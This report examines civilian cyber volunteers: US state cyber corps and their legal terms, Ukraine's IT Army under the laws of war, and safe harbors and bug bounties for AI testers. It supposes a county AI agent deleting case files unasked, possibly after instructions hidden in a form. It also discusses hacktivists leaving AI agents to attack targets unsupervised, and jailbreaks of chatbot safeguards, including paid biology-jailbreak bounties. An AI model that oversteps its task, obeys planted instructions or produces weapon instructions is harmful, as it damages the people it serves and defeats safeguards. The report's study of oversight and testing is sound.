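Michigan asks volunteers for two years of security experience, a basic certification and a score of at least 85% on four of five short tests, according to the National Governors Association's *Re-Envisioning State Cyber Response Capabilities* (2022). Applicants also need a clean background check and evidence that their employer supports them. Ohio looks for about five years' experience, and its teams must defend a simulated network against staged attacks. Evaluators judge how effective and nimble the teams are and how well they follow procedure before the Ohio National Guard certifies them for deployment, according to WVXU (2023).

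Wisconsin's volunteer corps admits people with no security background and trains them. In spring 2022 it had 216 volunteers, while Michigan had 64 and had hoped for 200. But only 62 of Wisconsin's volunteers had qualified to respond to incidents, so the two states could send out about the same number of people. Open admission still helps, because many members work for local governments and schools and take their training back with them. Wisconsin also invites every organisation that asks for help to join.

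### From the call for help to withdrawal

On 10 June 2024 Cleveland closed its City Hall and shut down the affected computer systems after a ransomware attack. Emergency services and utilities kept running. Employees returned two days later, but the building stayed closed to the public, according to Security Affairs. Officials refused to negotiate with the attackers.

An Ohio city hit by a cyberattack notifies its county emergency management agency, as it would after a natural disaster. Officials assess the attack, and the governor can then send the National Guard's cyber teams and, in more complex cases, the Ohio Cyber Reserve. *OhCR*, an article about the reserve, describes this process. The lawyer Razeeq (2024) reports in *Laying the Legal Foundation for Civilian Cyber Corps* that Cleveland has called in the reserve.

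Ohio's reservists go on state active duty only when the governor orders it. Under *Chapter 5923* of the Ohio Revised Code, an order to help civil authorities must specify who will go, where and when they report, and roughly how long the duty will last. The civil authorities set the mission, and the reservists' commander decides how to carry it out. Anyone named in the order must obey it, whereas volunteers in Michigan and New Jersey may decline any deployment.

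Volunteers and the victim need to agree on terms before the volunteers touch the victim's systems. The published accounts of the Cleveland response do not give its terms, but the *New Jersey Civilian Cyber Resilience Corps Charter* sets out New Jersey's. NJCCIC, the state's cybersecurity office, requires an agreement that covers access, confidentiality and liability. In an emergency, an executive can agree by e-mail or verbally until the parties can sign an agreement. The victim then gives the volunteers what they need, such as temporary user accounts or an escort through the building. The volunteers work alongside the victim's IT staff and report to one NJCCIC contact.

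Deployments vary greatly in size. In Ohio's first, in February 2021, the state chose a single reservist because he knew the affected network equipment. He worked remotely alongside the National Guard for four days and restored the network. *Ohio Cyber Reserve member deployed in cybersecurity response* (Beougher, 2021) does not name the government agency the reservist helped. In Cleveland, the reservists worked on site.

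Ohio's volunteer cyber reserve left Cleveland before the city had finished responding to the June 2024 attack. In late July, the head of the regional unit said that the reserve was "kind of finished", while the city was still investigating who had attacked it and how much ransom they wanted, according to Ideastream Public Media's *Cleveland will be dealing with fallout from June cyber attack for weeks* (2024). New Jersey's charter divides the work similarly. Volunteers leave once the crisis is stable or the agreed work is done, and NJCCIC holds a debriefing and writes a report. The victim remains responsible for notifying people whose data was stolen.

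Columbus needed help a month after Cleveland. On 18 July the city detected an intruder and cut its internet connection. The attackers had already copied personal data, though the city's statement, *Columbus Thwarted Ransomware Encryption of its IT Infrastructure* (2024), presented the disconnection as a success. By November Columbus had notified 500,000 people (Alger, *500,000 people impacted by ransomware attack on Columbus, Ohio*, 2024). The reserve helped with the response and recommended ways to prevent another attack, but it could not retrieve the stolen data.

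Columbus treated a volunteer without a state mandate very differently. It sued Goodwolf, an independent researcher who had told the media about the stolen data. The city later dropped the case in return for his accepting a permanent injunction limiting what non-public data he could disclose, according to SecureWorld (2024). The cases are not equivalent, since Goodwolf was publicising the breach and the reservists were repairing it, but he also lacked the governor's order and legal protection that they had.

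It is hard to tell how much the reserve sped up either recovery. A Cleveland technology commissioner called its work "critical", but the quote comes from Ohio Cyber Reserve's *Testimonials* page, where praise is to be expected. Razeeq offers a comparison with Clay County in neighbouring Indiana, which had no corps and was hit at around the same time. The county declared a disaster, and most of its functions were still offline nearly a month later. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a rural county and a large city differ in much more than their access to volunteers.

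### Who is in charge and who pays for mistakes

The four states have built their corps on different legal foundations.

| | Michigan | Wisconsin | Ohio | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of 2017 | No corps statute | State militia law | Charter under existing security laws |
| Who activates it | State technology department, at the victim's request | State emergency management, at the victim's request | The governor | NJCCIC, usually at the victim's request |
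| Whom it may help | Local government, education, non-profits, critical infrastructure | Public bodies and, by the 2022 account, critical infrastructure | Government and critical infrastructure; businesses and citizens who ask | State and local government, private critical infrastructure |
| Volunteers' status | Not state employees, agents or contractors | Left to agreements and general law | Civilian members of the militia, paid on active duty | Unpaid; not state employees or agents |
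| Accidental loss of data | Victim usually bears it | Left to agreements and general law | Member not liable for negligence | Victim waives its claim |
| Confidentiality | Exemption from public-records law | Left to agreements and general law | Members sign a non-disclosure agreement | Exemption claimed under existing law |

(The last three Wisconsin entries are inferences from the lack of a statute.)

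If a volunteer accidentally overwrites a town's only good backup of its tax records, the town is likely to bear the loss in both Michigan and New Jersey. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (2017), the volunteer is immune from a lawsuit unless they exceeded their authority, materially broke the volunteer agreement or acted with gross negligence, which the law defines as recklessness showing a substantial lack of concern about injury. The state is generally immune too, though it may choose to pay a claim against the volunteer. In New Jersey, the town signs away its right to sue over honest mistakes and may also have to cover claims that other people bring against the volunteers.

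Ohio also protects its reservists from negligence claims for acts within their duties. Anyone who alleges malice, bad faith or recklessness must first file against the state in its court of claims. Ohio Revised Code's *Civilian Cyber Security Reserve Forces* puts reservists under military justice while they are deployed, so they answer to a commander as well as to the courts. They are volunteers between deployments, but the state pays them during deployments at rates comparable to those of its own IT staff.

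Protecting the volunteers from liability makes sense, because few professionals would risk their savings to help a town they have no connection to. But it leaves the risk with the towns that could least afford to hire anyone else. A state could insure those towns against such losses, although that would add to the cost of a cheap programme.

Michigan exempts information that could identify potential victims or expose their security practices from its freedom of information law. New Jersey keeps its volunteers' names confidential, since attackers might target them or their employers. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but it leaves outsiders with far less information than DIVD's public case files provide. New Jersey's charter allows NJCCIC to share anonymised lessons with trusted partners, which would help other defenders but would not let residents judge how well volunteers had served their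 town.

### Why Wisconsin uses its volunteers more

Razeeq reported in 2024 that Wisconsin used its volunteers for incident response more often than other states did, and attributed this to Wisconsin's lack of a statute governing their use. Laws in other states can require an order from the governor before volunteers respond, or bar them from helping certain victims, such as a privately owned water company. Razeeq gave no deployment figures and did not recommend that other states do without a statute.

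The missing statute is probably only part of the explanation. Michigan's law has let its technology department send volunteers without involving the governor since January 2018, yet by mid-2022 the state had done so only a handful of times. Wisconsin officials also encouraged calls by touring the state to explain the service and asking organisations to report even minor incidents. They told victims with cyber insurance to contact the corps and their insurer at the same time, so that volunteers could start work while the insurer completed its paperwork and hired a response firm. Federal grants averaging nearly $600,000 a year paid for training and equipment.

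Towns will call the corps only if they know it exists and trust it. Alan Greenberg, Wisconsin's chief information security officer, said in Government Technology's *Volunteers to the Ready* that organisations may be cautious about a new volunteer programme. If another state gave its volunteers the same legal freedom as Wisconsin's but did not copy the outreach, they might well get no calls.

### Oklahoma, Virginia and the newer programmes

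Legal doubts slowed other states. Virginia's governor vetoed a proposal to study whether a corps was feasible, arguing that the state had to address other legal issues first. Oklahoma slowed its programme partly to examine the problems of operating without a statute. The open questions include who is responsible for deleted data and whether residents can demand the volunteers' records. The think tank New America published a model law, *Civilian Cyber Corps* (2024), and several states have since considered adopting model legislation.

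Oklahoma was still developing its corps at the start of 2026. Its early recruits included a petrol station attendant who plays video games and a school football coach who also looks after the school's computers. It is less clear whether Virginia has a working programme. *Testimony on SB183* (2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, lists Virginia, Michigan, Wisconsin, Texas, Ohio and Louisiana as the six states with working programmes. Aspen Digital's *States Are Leading on Cyber Volunteering* (2025) also counted six, but included Maryland instead of Virginia. Two of the three people who signed the testimony also wrote the Aspen article, so the difference may reflect a change in what they counted. The testimony concerned a bill to create a Maryland Cyber Reserve, which was before a committee in February 2026.

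New Jersey started its corps without passing a new law: a state security task force chartered it under existing powers. This was quicker, but a charter cannot create the kind of immunity that Michigan's legislature granted. New Jersey relies instead on the federal Volunteer Protection Act, existing state law and the waivers that victims sign.

### Deployments and savings

Public figures on deployments are scarce and measure different things. Ohio's reserve had carried out only two incident responses by June 2022, the second of which took six members several weeks. By September 2024, Razeeq credited it with assisting more than 30 local governments, schools and infrastructure operators in three years. The higher figure probably includes security assessments, which do not need an order from the governor. The governor has since authorised at least one more response, to an attack on Cleveland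 Municipal Court, according to Government Technology's *Nat’l Guard Assisted on Cleveland Municipal Court Cyber Attack*. The court was still closed after the reservists were deployed.

Nationally, about 3,900 volunteers in 50 groups served around 500 organisations a year as of May 2025, according to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. That is an average of about ten organisations per group. These figures include groups that no state runs.

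The same centre told Maryland's legislators that every dollar spent on Wisconsin's corps saved victims $1.40 in costs such as response and recovery. A later guidebook from the centre put the gross economic value of a state corps at between $1.4 million and $7.5 million a year, according to Help Net Security's *US states step up cyber defenses to protect local communities*. Neither the testimony nor the article explains how these figures were calculated. The savings depend heavily on what victims would have done without the volunteers. A town that would have hired a firm for $50,000 saved that amount, but if it would have struggled on alone, the saving is the cost of a longer outage, which is much harder to estimate. The word "gross" also suggests that the guidebook's estimate does not subtract the cost of running the programme. The centre helps lead a network of volunteer groups, so it has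 an interest in good results. The figures are plausible, but legislators should ask for the calculation before budgeting on them.

### What a state corps could do in an AI incident

The Michigan and Ohio statutes and New Jersey's charter do not mention AI, so everything in this part is inferred from the powers they grant. For example, a county might process benefit applications with an AI agent that the developer runs on its own servers, and the agent might begin deleting case files that nobody asked it to delete.

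Michigan could probably send its volunteers to deal with a malfunctioning AI agent, because its law covers any event on a network that endangers computers or the information on them, whether or not there is an attacker. A chatbot that gives residents wrong advice about their benefits would be a harder case, because it doesn't endanger any computer or stored record. Ohio's law provides for protection from "cyber attacks", and a malfunctioning agent may not count as one. Ohio's governor also has a separate power to call out the militia for residents' safety and welfare, which might cover such a case.

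On arrival, the volunteers could do a good deal with ordinary incident response skills. They could cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, which would stop it from reaching the county's files even if it kept running on the developer's servers. They could then copy the county's records of what staff had asked the agent to do and what it had changed, restore the files from backups and list the applicants affected.

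Finding the cause would be harder. The county can give volunteers access only to systems it controls, and the logs of the agent's intermediate steps may exist only on the developer's servers. Without those logs, the team might not be able to tell whether an outsider had manipulated the agent with instructions hidden in an application form or the model had failed on its own. The team also could not examine the model, compare the incident with those at other customers, or stop the agent from doing the same thing in the next county. Neither the statutes nor the charter lets volunteers demand any of this from a company that has not asked for their help.

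The team would have much more control if the county ran a downloaded model on its own machine. The team could save a copy of the model and the logs, then switch the system off. It would still need someone who knows how to test a model, but Michigan's entrance tests cover networks, incident response and forensics. People who can test models may well work for AI developers. New Jersey's rule that members disclose any employer who sells to the victim would then matter, because an employee of the developer would have a reason to blame the county's set-up.

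Volunteer corps in Wisconsin and Ohio already assess local governments' security before incidents occur, and they could check AI contracts during the same visits. A useful contract would require the developer to keep logs for a fixed period, hand them over within hours of an incident, and name someone with the authority to suspend the AI agent. A small county has little power to negotiate such terms with a large developer, but a state buying on behalf of all its counties would have more.

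## The IT Army of Ukraine and the rules proposed for civilian hackers

The IT Army of Ukraine is a volunteer force that attacks Russian websites and networks. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, called for recruits on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion. Its volunteers set out to cause harm, unlike those in the American state corps.

Ukrainian officials had discussed a volunteer cyber force for years, partly because they admired the cyber unit of the Estonian Defence League, which is purely defensive. But they had no clear structure ready when Russia invaded, according to *The IT Army of Ukraine* (2022), a report by Stefan Soesanto of ETH Zurich.

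### How an attack works

To join the IT Army, volunteers only had to subscribe to its public channel on Telegram, a messaging app. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes an organisation with two parts, the public channel and an in-house team that probably has links to Ukraine's defence and intelligence services. Administrators post targets on the channel two or three times a week, and volunteers attack them with tools they download from GitHub, a site for sharing code.

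Most of these are distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers send a server so many requests that real customers can't get through. If 5,000 volunteers each send 20 megabits a second (invented figures), the target receives 100 gigabits a second. The server usually recovers once the traffic stops. Volunteers need little skill, because the administrators pick the target and the tool sends the requests. A volunteer may not know what a listed address is for.

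The targets have included Sberbank, the Moscow Stock Exchange, online pharmacies, retailers and food delivery services. The Conversation adds the energy company Gazprom and reports that volunteers have also stolen and published data.

### Size and effect

The Telegram channel reached about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. The number of attackers was surely much lower, since journalists, curious people and presumably Russian officials could subscribe too.

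The effect of the attacks is also hard to establish. The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks* lists one month's claims, which covered a satellite communications system, several internet providers and a ticket payment system, and warns that many such claims are difficult to verify. The best-supported case is an attack in late October 2023 on the largest telecom and internet providers in Russian-occupied Ukraine. According to CEPA, a think tank, the providers acknowledged that Ukrainian hacker groups had driven them offline.

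*Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022) is more sceptical. It examines attacks on both countries and discussions in a pro-Ukraine volunteer group, and draws on interviews with people who had defaced many Russian or Ukrainian websites. It concludes that the organised, motivated and skilled civilian force that commentators had predicted had not appeared. The paper dates from August 2022, and a smaller group of volunteers may have become more capable later, as the attack on the internet providers suggests. CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine* notes that fewer IT Army attacks have been documented since 2022, as other Ukrainian groups formed independently.

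### A reserve that parliament has not approved

*The Cyber Corps* (Soesanto, 2026) reports that the IT Army has since split internally. The article describes a small hacktivist group, the Cyber Corps, which appeared on Telegram on 1 July 2024 and claimed that officers of Ukraine's military intelligence service had created it. If the claim is true, its members can hardly be called independent volunteers.

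A bill to create Cyber Forces within the Ukrainian military would give civilian specialists a formal place in them. Parliament received it in December 2024 and approved it in principle in October 2025. By February 2026 a parliamentary committee and the military had revised it for its second reading, according to LB.ua's *Законопроєкт про Кіберсили ЗСУ допрацювали до другого читання* (2026). In March parliament put it off again. TSN's *Закон про кіберсили “завис” у Раді* recounts that Fedorov, by then defence minister, had urged deputies to pass it, while the deputy Mariana Bezuhla objected that the new force would duplicate the security service's powers. The bill was still pending in June. The serviceman Viktor Taran complains in an opinion piece, *Кибервойска Украины воюют без закона*, that cyber units have fought since 2022 without a proper legal basis. He puts Russia's direct losses from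 these military units' attacks at $220 million in 2025, a figure that does not cover the IT Army.

The bill provides for a reserve whose members would train periodically and serve for limited periods. According to Sud.ua's *У ЗСУ готуються створити Кіберсили*, they could work remotely from anywhere in the world if their commanders ordered it, and foreigners and stateless people could join if they passed a selection process. An earlier Sud.ua article, *Цивільних фахівців можуть залучати до виконання завдань з кібероборони*, mentions only Ukrainian citizens and explains that reservists would not have to become soldiers.

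Selection for a reserve of this kind would exclude most people who only subscribed to the IT Army's channel. The reserve would also make the chain of command much clearer. But if reservists remained civilians under the law of war, they could still lack the legal protection that captured soldiers have.

### The eight rules and four obligations

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, neither forbids hacking as such nor bars civilians from cyber operations against military assets. In October 2023 advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, published eight rules drawn from it for civilian hackers. ICRC (2023) presents them as a minimum for everyone who hacks in a war, whichever side they support. In paraphrase, they are:

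1. Attack no civilian object, including companies, public services and private property.
2. Use no malware that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian systems indiscriminately.
3. When attacking a military target, do everything feasible to spare civilians, and stop if the harm to them may be excessive or you don't understand the consequences.
4. Leave medical and humanitarian facilities alone.
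5. Attack nothing that people need to survive, such as a drinking water system, and nothing that could release dangerous forces, such as a dam.
6. Make no threats of violence to terrorise civilians.
7. Do not encourage or help others to break the law of war.
8. Follow the rules even if the enemy does not.

An "attack" here means an operation reasonably expected to damage, disable or destroy objects, or to injure or kill people. Breaking into a system only to read information is not an attack. The seventh rule applies most directly to the IT Army's administrators, because the ICRC's example of a violation is sharing technical details in a channel to help others attack civilian institutions.

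The same document lists four obligations of states. A state is responsible when hackers break international law on its instructions or under its direction or control. It must not encourage civilians to violate the law of war, through any channel or app. It must take feasible steps to prevent violations by hackers on its territory. It must also prosecute war crimes and suppress other violations, so a government fails in this duty if it ignores attacks on enemy civilians. ICRC (2025) later repeated that civilians who hack in a war must find out what limits the law sets, whether they act alone, in groups or as employees of technology companies.

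### How the hacker groups answered

KillNet, a pro-Russian group known for DDoS attacks on Ukrainian and Western targets, first responded to the rules by asking why it should listen to the Red Cross, as The Strategist noted in its commentary. Within days, its leader told the BBC that the group would accept the rules. The IT Army's spokesman also hesitated at first, telling the BBC that following the rules could put one side at a disadvantage, but then promised that the group would make its best efforts. Anonymous Sudan, another group that attacked Western targets, refused.

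These promises had some value because they acknowledged limits, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they were kept. The attack on internet providers in occupied Ukraine came about three weeks later. It did not necessarily break the rules, because soldiers may have used the same networks. But the providers also had civilian customers, and the third rule required the attackers to consider how an outage would affect them. A public account of how the attackers had weighed this would have shown whether they took the promise seriously.

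### When a volunteer becomes a lawful target

Armies may not attack civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions that an act must meet to count as direct participation. Saito and colleagues explain them in detail.

The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must also be meant to support one side against another. Finally, it must cause the harm directly, either in a single causal step or as an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. Everyone on the team carrying out a drone strike meets this last condition, including people who only collect data or relay orders. People who finance or manufacture the weapon do not take a direct part, even if the strike could not happen without them.

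A volunteer who meets all three conditions can lawfully be attacked by missile, bullet or cyber operation, and the computers they use may become military objectives. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that experts disagreed over whether someone who hacks repeatedly can be attacked continuously or only during each operation.

Volunteers can also take a direct part in hostilities without attacking anything themselves. Hackers from the Fenix centre, helped by volunteers from the group InformNapalm, broke into the accounts of dozens of Russian servicemen and watched drone routes in real time until February 2026. They passed the data to Ukraine's forces, which used it to intercept drones and strike command posts, according to InformNapalm's account in Timpul's *Rusia a folosit turnurile de telefonie mobilă din Belarus*. Reading the accounts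 was not an "attack" under the ICRC's definition, but supplying the location for a particular strike looks much like the work of the drone team's data collectors.

Soldiers cannot be prosecuted for lawful acts of war, and they become prisoners of war when captured. Civilian hackers have neither protection, so a volunteer who disables an army's network can go to prison for an act that would be lawful for a soldier.

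### When the state is responsible

Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility makes a state responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Fedorov's general appeal for volunteers would probably not make Ukraine responsible for everything they did afterwards. The case for holding Ukraine responsible would be much stronger if an official chose a bank and told volunteers to attack it.

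Courts have demanded detailed proof of control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for all the abuses of the contras, Nicaraguan rebels it had financed and equipped, because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in question. In the IT Army's case, a court would have to establish who ran the in-house team and who approved each target. The other three obligations apply even if the court cannot establish this.

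### An attack from Rotterdam

In a hypothetical case, a student in Rotterdam sees the address of a Russian online pharmacy on the IT Army's channel. She and thousands of others run the recommended tool against the site, and patients can't order medicine for six hours.

The pharmacy is a civilian object, so if the outage counts as disabling it, the volunteer has broken the first rule, and perhaps the fourth. The administrator who posted the address has probably broken the seventh. The volunteer took part in a coordinated operation with a named target, so the causation condition may well be met even though her own computer made almost no difference. But the attack did not affect Russia's military, and it fell short of the required harm unless the outage was likely to injure patients. She therefore probably keeps her protection from attack.

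Ukraine is responsible if its officials chose the pharmacy and instructed the volunteers. The Netherlands must take feasible steps to prevent such violations from its territory, but it is not responsible for the student's act merely because she lives there.

Dutch criminal law applies because she acted in the Netherlands, where deliberately blocking access to a computer system by flooding it with data is a crime. Russia can also claim jurisdiction because the damage occurred there. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to criminalise serious interference with computer systems and to help one another investigate. Ukraine and the Netherlands are members but Russia is not, so Dutch police would probably struggle to get the pharmacy's logs. The Dutch test that protects DIVD's volunteers would do little to help her, because she set out to cause an outage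 rather than expose a weakness.

If she had instead attacked a Russian army supply network, the law of war would not have forbidden it, provided she took care to spare civilians. But she would have been more likely to become a lawful target, and Dutch criminal law would still have applied.

### Volunteers who launch AI agents

Saito and colleagues argue that AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps, make the causation condition hard to apply. The condition causes little trouble when a volunteer runs an attack script drafted with a language model, or approves each step an agent proposes. They see more difficulty when a hacktivist tells a group of agents to attack a Russian military logistics provider and then leaves them to work unsupervised. Over hours or days, the agents find the weaknesses, write the attack code and decide when to use it. Nobody has yet documented a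 volunteer doing this in the war.

The harm then comes many steps after the last human act, and there is no joint operation by a team of people that the hacktivist could be part of. Saito and colleagues conclude that the guidance would treat launching the agents like financing or weapons research, which would leave the hacktivist protected from attack. They argue that a computer worm is different because its author fixes its decision rules in advance.

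They propose recording how much a person specified when launching an agent, on a scale from level 1, where the instructions fix the target, method and steps, to level 5, where the instructions give only an objective. They place their own example at level 5, but the hacktivist in it has named the organisation to attack, which looks more like level 4, where they consider the existing law workable. They also concede that platforms could log these levels only for agents they host, while hacktivists can run agents on their own machines.

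Even if their reading is right, it settles only whether an enemy may attack the hacktivist. Prosecutors could still bring charges, and the ICRC's third rule would still require the hacktivist to stop an attack that threatened excessive harm to civilians, which someone who has walked away from the computer can't do.

### Whether states should use such volunteers

An invaded country has good reason to accept help from anyone who offers it, but there is little evidence for the claim in The Conversation's article that the IT Army's role in the war is crucial. Fenix's surveillance would be a better argument for accepting volunteers' help if InformNapalm's account is accurate, but it required skill, secrecy and close contact with the military, none of which a public channel provides.

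Outages at banks and large companies fall on customers who did not start the war. Supporters can also argue that these businesses fund Russia's war, but that argument has no obvious limit, since almost every business pays taxes. They can add that a few hours offline is minor beside what Ukrainians endure, but under the eighth rule, revenge is not an excuse.

Critics also worry about escalation. According to CyberScoop's *Research questions potentially dangerous implications of Ukraine’s IT Army*, Soesanto warned in 2022 that the EU and NATO were not fully facing the IT Army's possible consequences, and that volunteers could draw other countries or private companies into the conflict. Governments can reduce this risk by enforcing their own hacking laws to show that they don't back the attacks, but many would find it awkward to prosecute people for helping a country they support.

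CSIS is concerned that thousands of people now have attack tools they could later use for crime. Such tools were easy to find before the war, and *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* suggests that most casual participants lose interest. The few who stay and improve are more worrying, and Soesanto thinks the IT Army could develop into an advanced and lasting threat.

Ukraine could address much of this criticism without waiting for parliament to act. Administrators choose the targets, so they could immediately stop listing pharmacies, shops and banks, and most volunteers would then have no list of civilian targets to follow.

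## Safe harbors and bug bounties for people who test AI models

A safe harbor is a promise, by a company or in law, not to take action against researchers who act in good faith within stated limits. People who test AI models need one because outsiders usually have to try to defeat a model's safeguards to learn whether they work, and developers' usage policies forbid that. A tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison may only want the developer to fix the fault, but her prompts look the same as those of someone who intends to poison people.

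### What a tester risks

A prosecutor can charge the tester, and the developer can sue her or close her account. In the United States, the main criminal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* explains that the law carries both criminal and civil penalties for certain kinds of hacking. It applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A tester with an ordinary account has permission to use the model, so the legal question is whether she loses that permission by breaking the terms she agreed to.

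Losing the account is the most likely of these risks. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or suspend researchers who report flaws. The underlying research found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) called this an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. Developers have since opened several reporting channels, but a banned finder still can't check whether the repair works.

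### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

On 19 May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors must apply the definition in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors. It requires researchers to access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith. They must work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, and the department's announcement warned that claiming to do research is "not a free pass" for bad faith.

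Another part of the policy probably gives more protection to people who test chatbots. Federal prosecutors will not bring a case solely because someone broke the terms of service of a website open to the general public, even one that requires paid registration. The department's examples include embellishing a dating profile and using a pseudonym on a site that bans them. A person who asks a public chatbot for forbidden text through her own account is in a similar position. She loses this protection if the company expressly withdraws her permission, for instance in a cease-and-desist letter that she receives and understands. If she then opens a second account to keep testing, prosecutors may treat her access as unauthorized.

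Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they intend to go against the specialists' written recommendation. But a defendant can't enforce the policy in court, because the department states that it creates no legal rights. A later administration could also rewrite it, and it doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors. The policy doesn't affect civil liability under the Act either, as a legal analysis published by Mondaq points out, so a developer could sue a tester whom prosecutors had decided not to charge.

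The policy is less clear about tests of a model's behaviour, because the definition covers only a "security flaw or vulnerability". A tester who gets an AI agent to hand over another customer's files has clearly found a security flaw. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions arguably exposes one too, because it defeats a safeguard. But a test showing that a recruitment model marks down older applicants reveals a fault that has little to do with security. HackerOne, the bug bounty company, pressed the department for guidance on AI, and its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

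The gap is probably smaller than Cohen's remark suggests, at least in criminal law. The person testing the recruitment model through her own account has usually only broken the terms of service, and the department has said it won't prosecute that. She is at greater risk of a lawsuit or a ban, and only the company can promise her protection from those.

### HackerOne's safe harbor, clause by clause

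HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard version of such a promise, on 20 January 2026. It accompanies HackerOne's 2022 safe harbor for research on ordinary software. The full text is in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, where "we" refers to the company that adopts it.

The company begins by saying that it considers good-faith AI research authorised. This is the most useful sentence in the statement, because liability under the computer-crime law depends on authorisation.

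It then exempts the researcher, on a "limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policies that would interfere with the research. This clause deals with the tester's most common problem, but it is the vaguest in the statement. The statement does not define "limited" or expressly promise to keep her account open. An automated filter could suspend her for suspicious prompts before any employee checked whether the safe harbor covered her.

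The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even if she bypasses technical measures that protect the system. That wording matters because American copyright law separately restricts breaking digital locks, and a developer might argue that a jailbreak breaks one.

If a third party takes legal action against a tester, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith, if she asks and it has the information. It does not offer to pay for her defence.

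HackerOne's definition of good-faith research closely follows the Justice Department's, with two helpful changes. It covers a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which would include the recruitment model's bias. It also drops the word "solely", so researchers who want a bounty or a publication as well as a safer product have less reason to worry that it excludes them.

In return, the researcher must design her tests to avoid harm and use the results primarily to improve safety. She may lose protection if she does unnecessary damage, takes sensitive data, copies the system to build a competing product, or withholds findings until someone pays. She should ask the company before doing anything she is unsure about. The promise applies only to research "reported to us while this program is active", so on a strict reading, a researcher who finds nothing and files no report has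 no protection.

Companies can authorise tests only of systems they own or control. If an airline adopts the safe harbor for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model, the airline's promise not to sue testers doesn't bind the model's developer. Rob Enderle, an industry analyst, suggested in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* that firms offering security services would be shielded from much of the liability if something went wrong. The safe harbor's text supports a narrower claim, because it applies only to the company that adopts it.

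It is unclear which companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne switches on the older safe harbor by default for new programmes, but a company must choose the AI version, according to HackerOne's instructions. A badge then appears on the company's programme page. The launch announcement named no adopters, though it listed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among HackerOne's customers. The AI safe-harbor field was empty in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's public bounty on 7 May 2026, and in its record of the disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed that day. The empty fields do not show that Anthropic refused the safe harbor, and it may have adopted it since.

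Anthropic's bounty has a safe harbor that protects researchers who act in good faith "in our sole determination". HackerOne advises companies against reserving that decision for themselves. It recommends that the two sides try to agree on what counts as good faith and rely on accepted practice if they can't, and that the company never withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne's advice is better, because a researcher most needs protection when she is in a dispute with the company.

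### How far a finder may go

In 2026 researchers at the security start-up Hacktron AI used Claude to look for flaws in OpenAI's systems as part of OpenAI's bug bounty. Rai relays the Wall Street Journal's account in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*. The researchers exploited a flaw in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum, and obtained login tokens that also worked for ChatGPT and the code-sharing site GitHub. They got into one employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository, where they proposed a change to the code to prove they had access. They did not explore sensitive information, and OpenAI fixed the flaws after they reported them.

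The researchers had a good reason to go further than the forum, because a flaw in forum software sounds minor until someone shows that it leads to the company's source code. But Anthropic's bounty rules, which did not apply to this case, would have required them to stop sooner. Those rules let researchers exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists, require them to report any data they see by accident, and forbid compromising anyone else's account, as the researchers did when they entered the employee's. The proposed code change is also debatable. It showed that an intruder could try to alter the code, but opening the repository had already proved access. Still, the researchers showed more restraint than Henk Krol did with the Dutch laboratory's medical records.

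Someone testing a model faces the equivalent question of how much dangerous material to collect. She needs some of it to show that a safeguard failed, but a complete set of weapon instructions on her laptop is itself a hazard. Good faith should normally mean stopping once the failure is clear and removing the dangerous details from the report. The developers' biology bounties, however, pay for full answers to dangerous questions, which gives the companies a fair reason to vet participants, whatever one thinks of the other terms.

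### The biology bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks of their biology safeguards. "Universal" here means that the technique works for a wide range of harmful questions put to one model, whereas Longpre and colleagues use the word for flaws that affect several developers' models. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before they try to make the model answer a set of biological questions chosen by the company.

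OpenAI's first biology bounty, announced in July 2025, paid $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all ten questions (OpenAI, 2025). A later round for GPT-5.5 cut the number of questions to five. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a continuous private programme for its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success.

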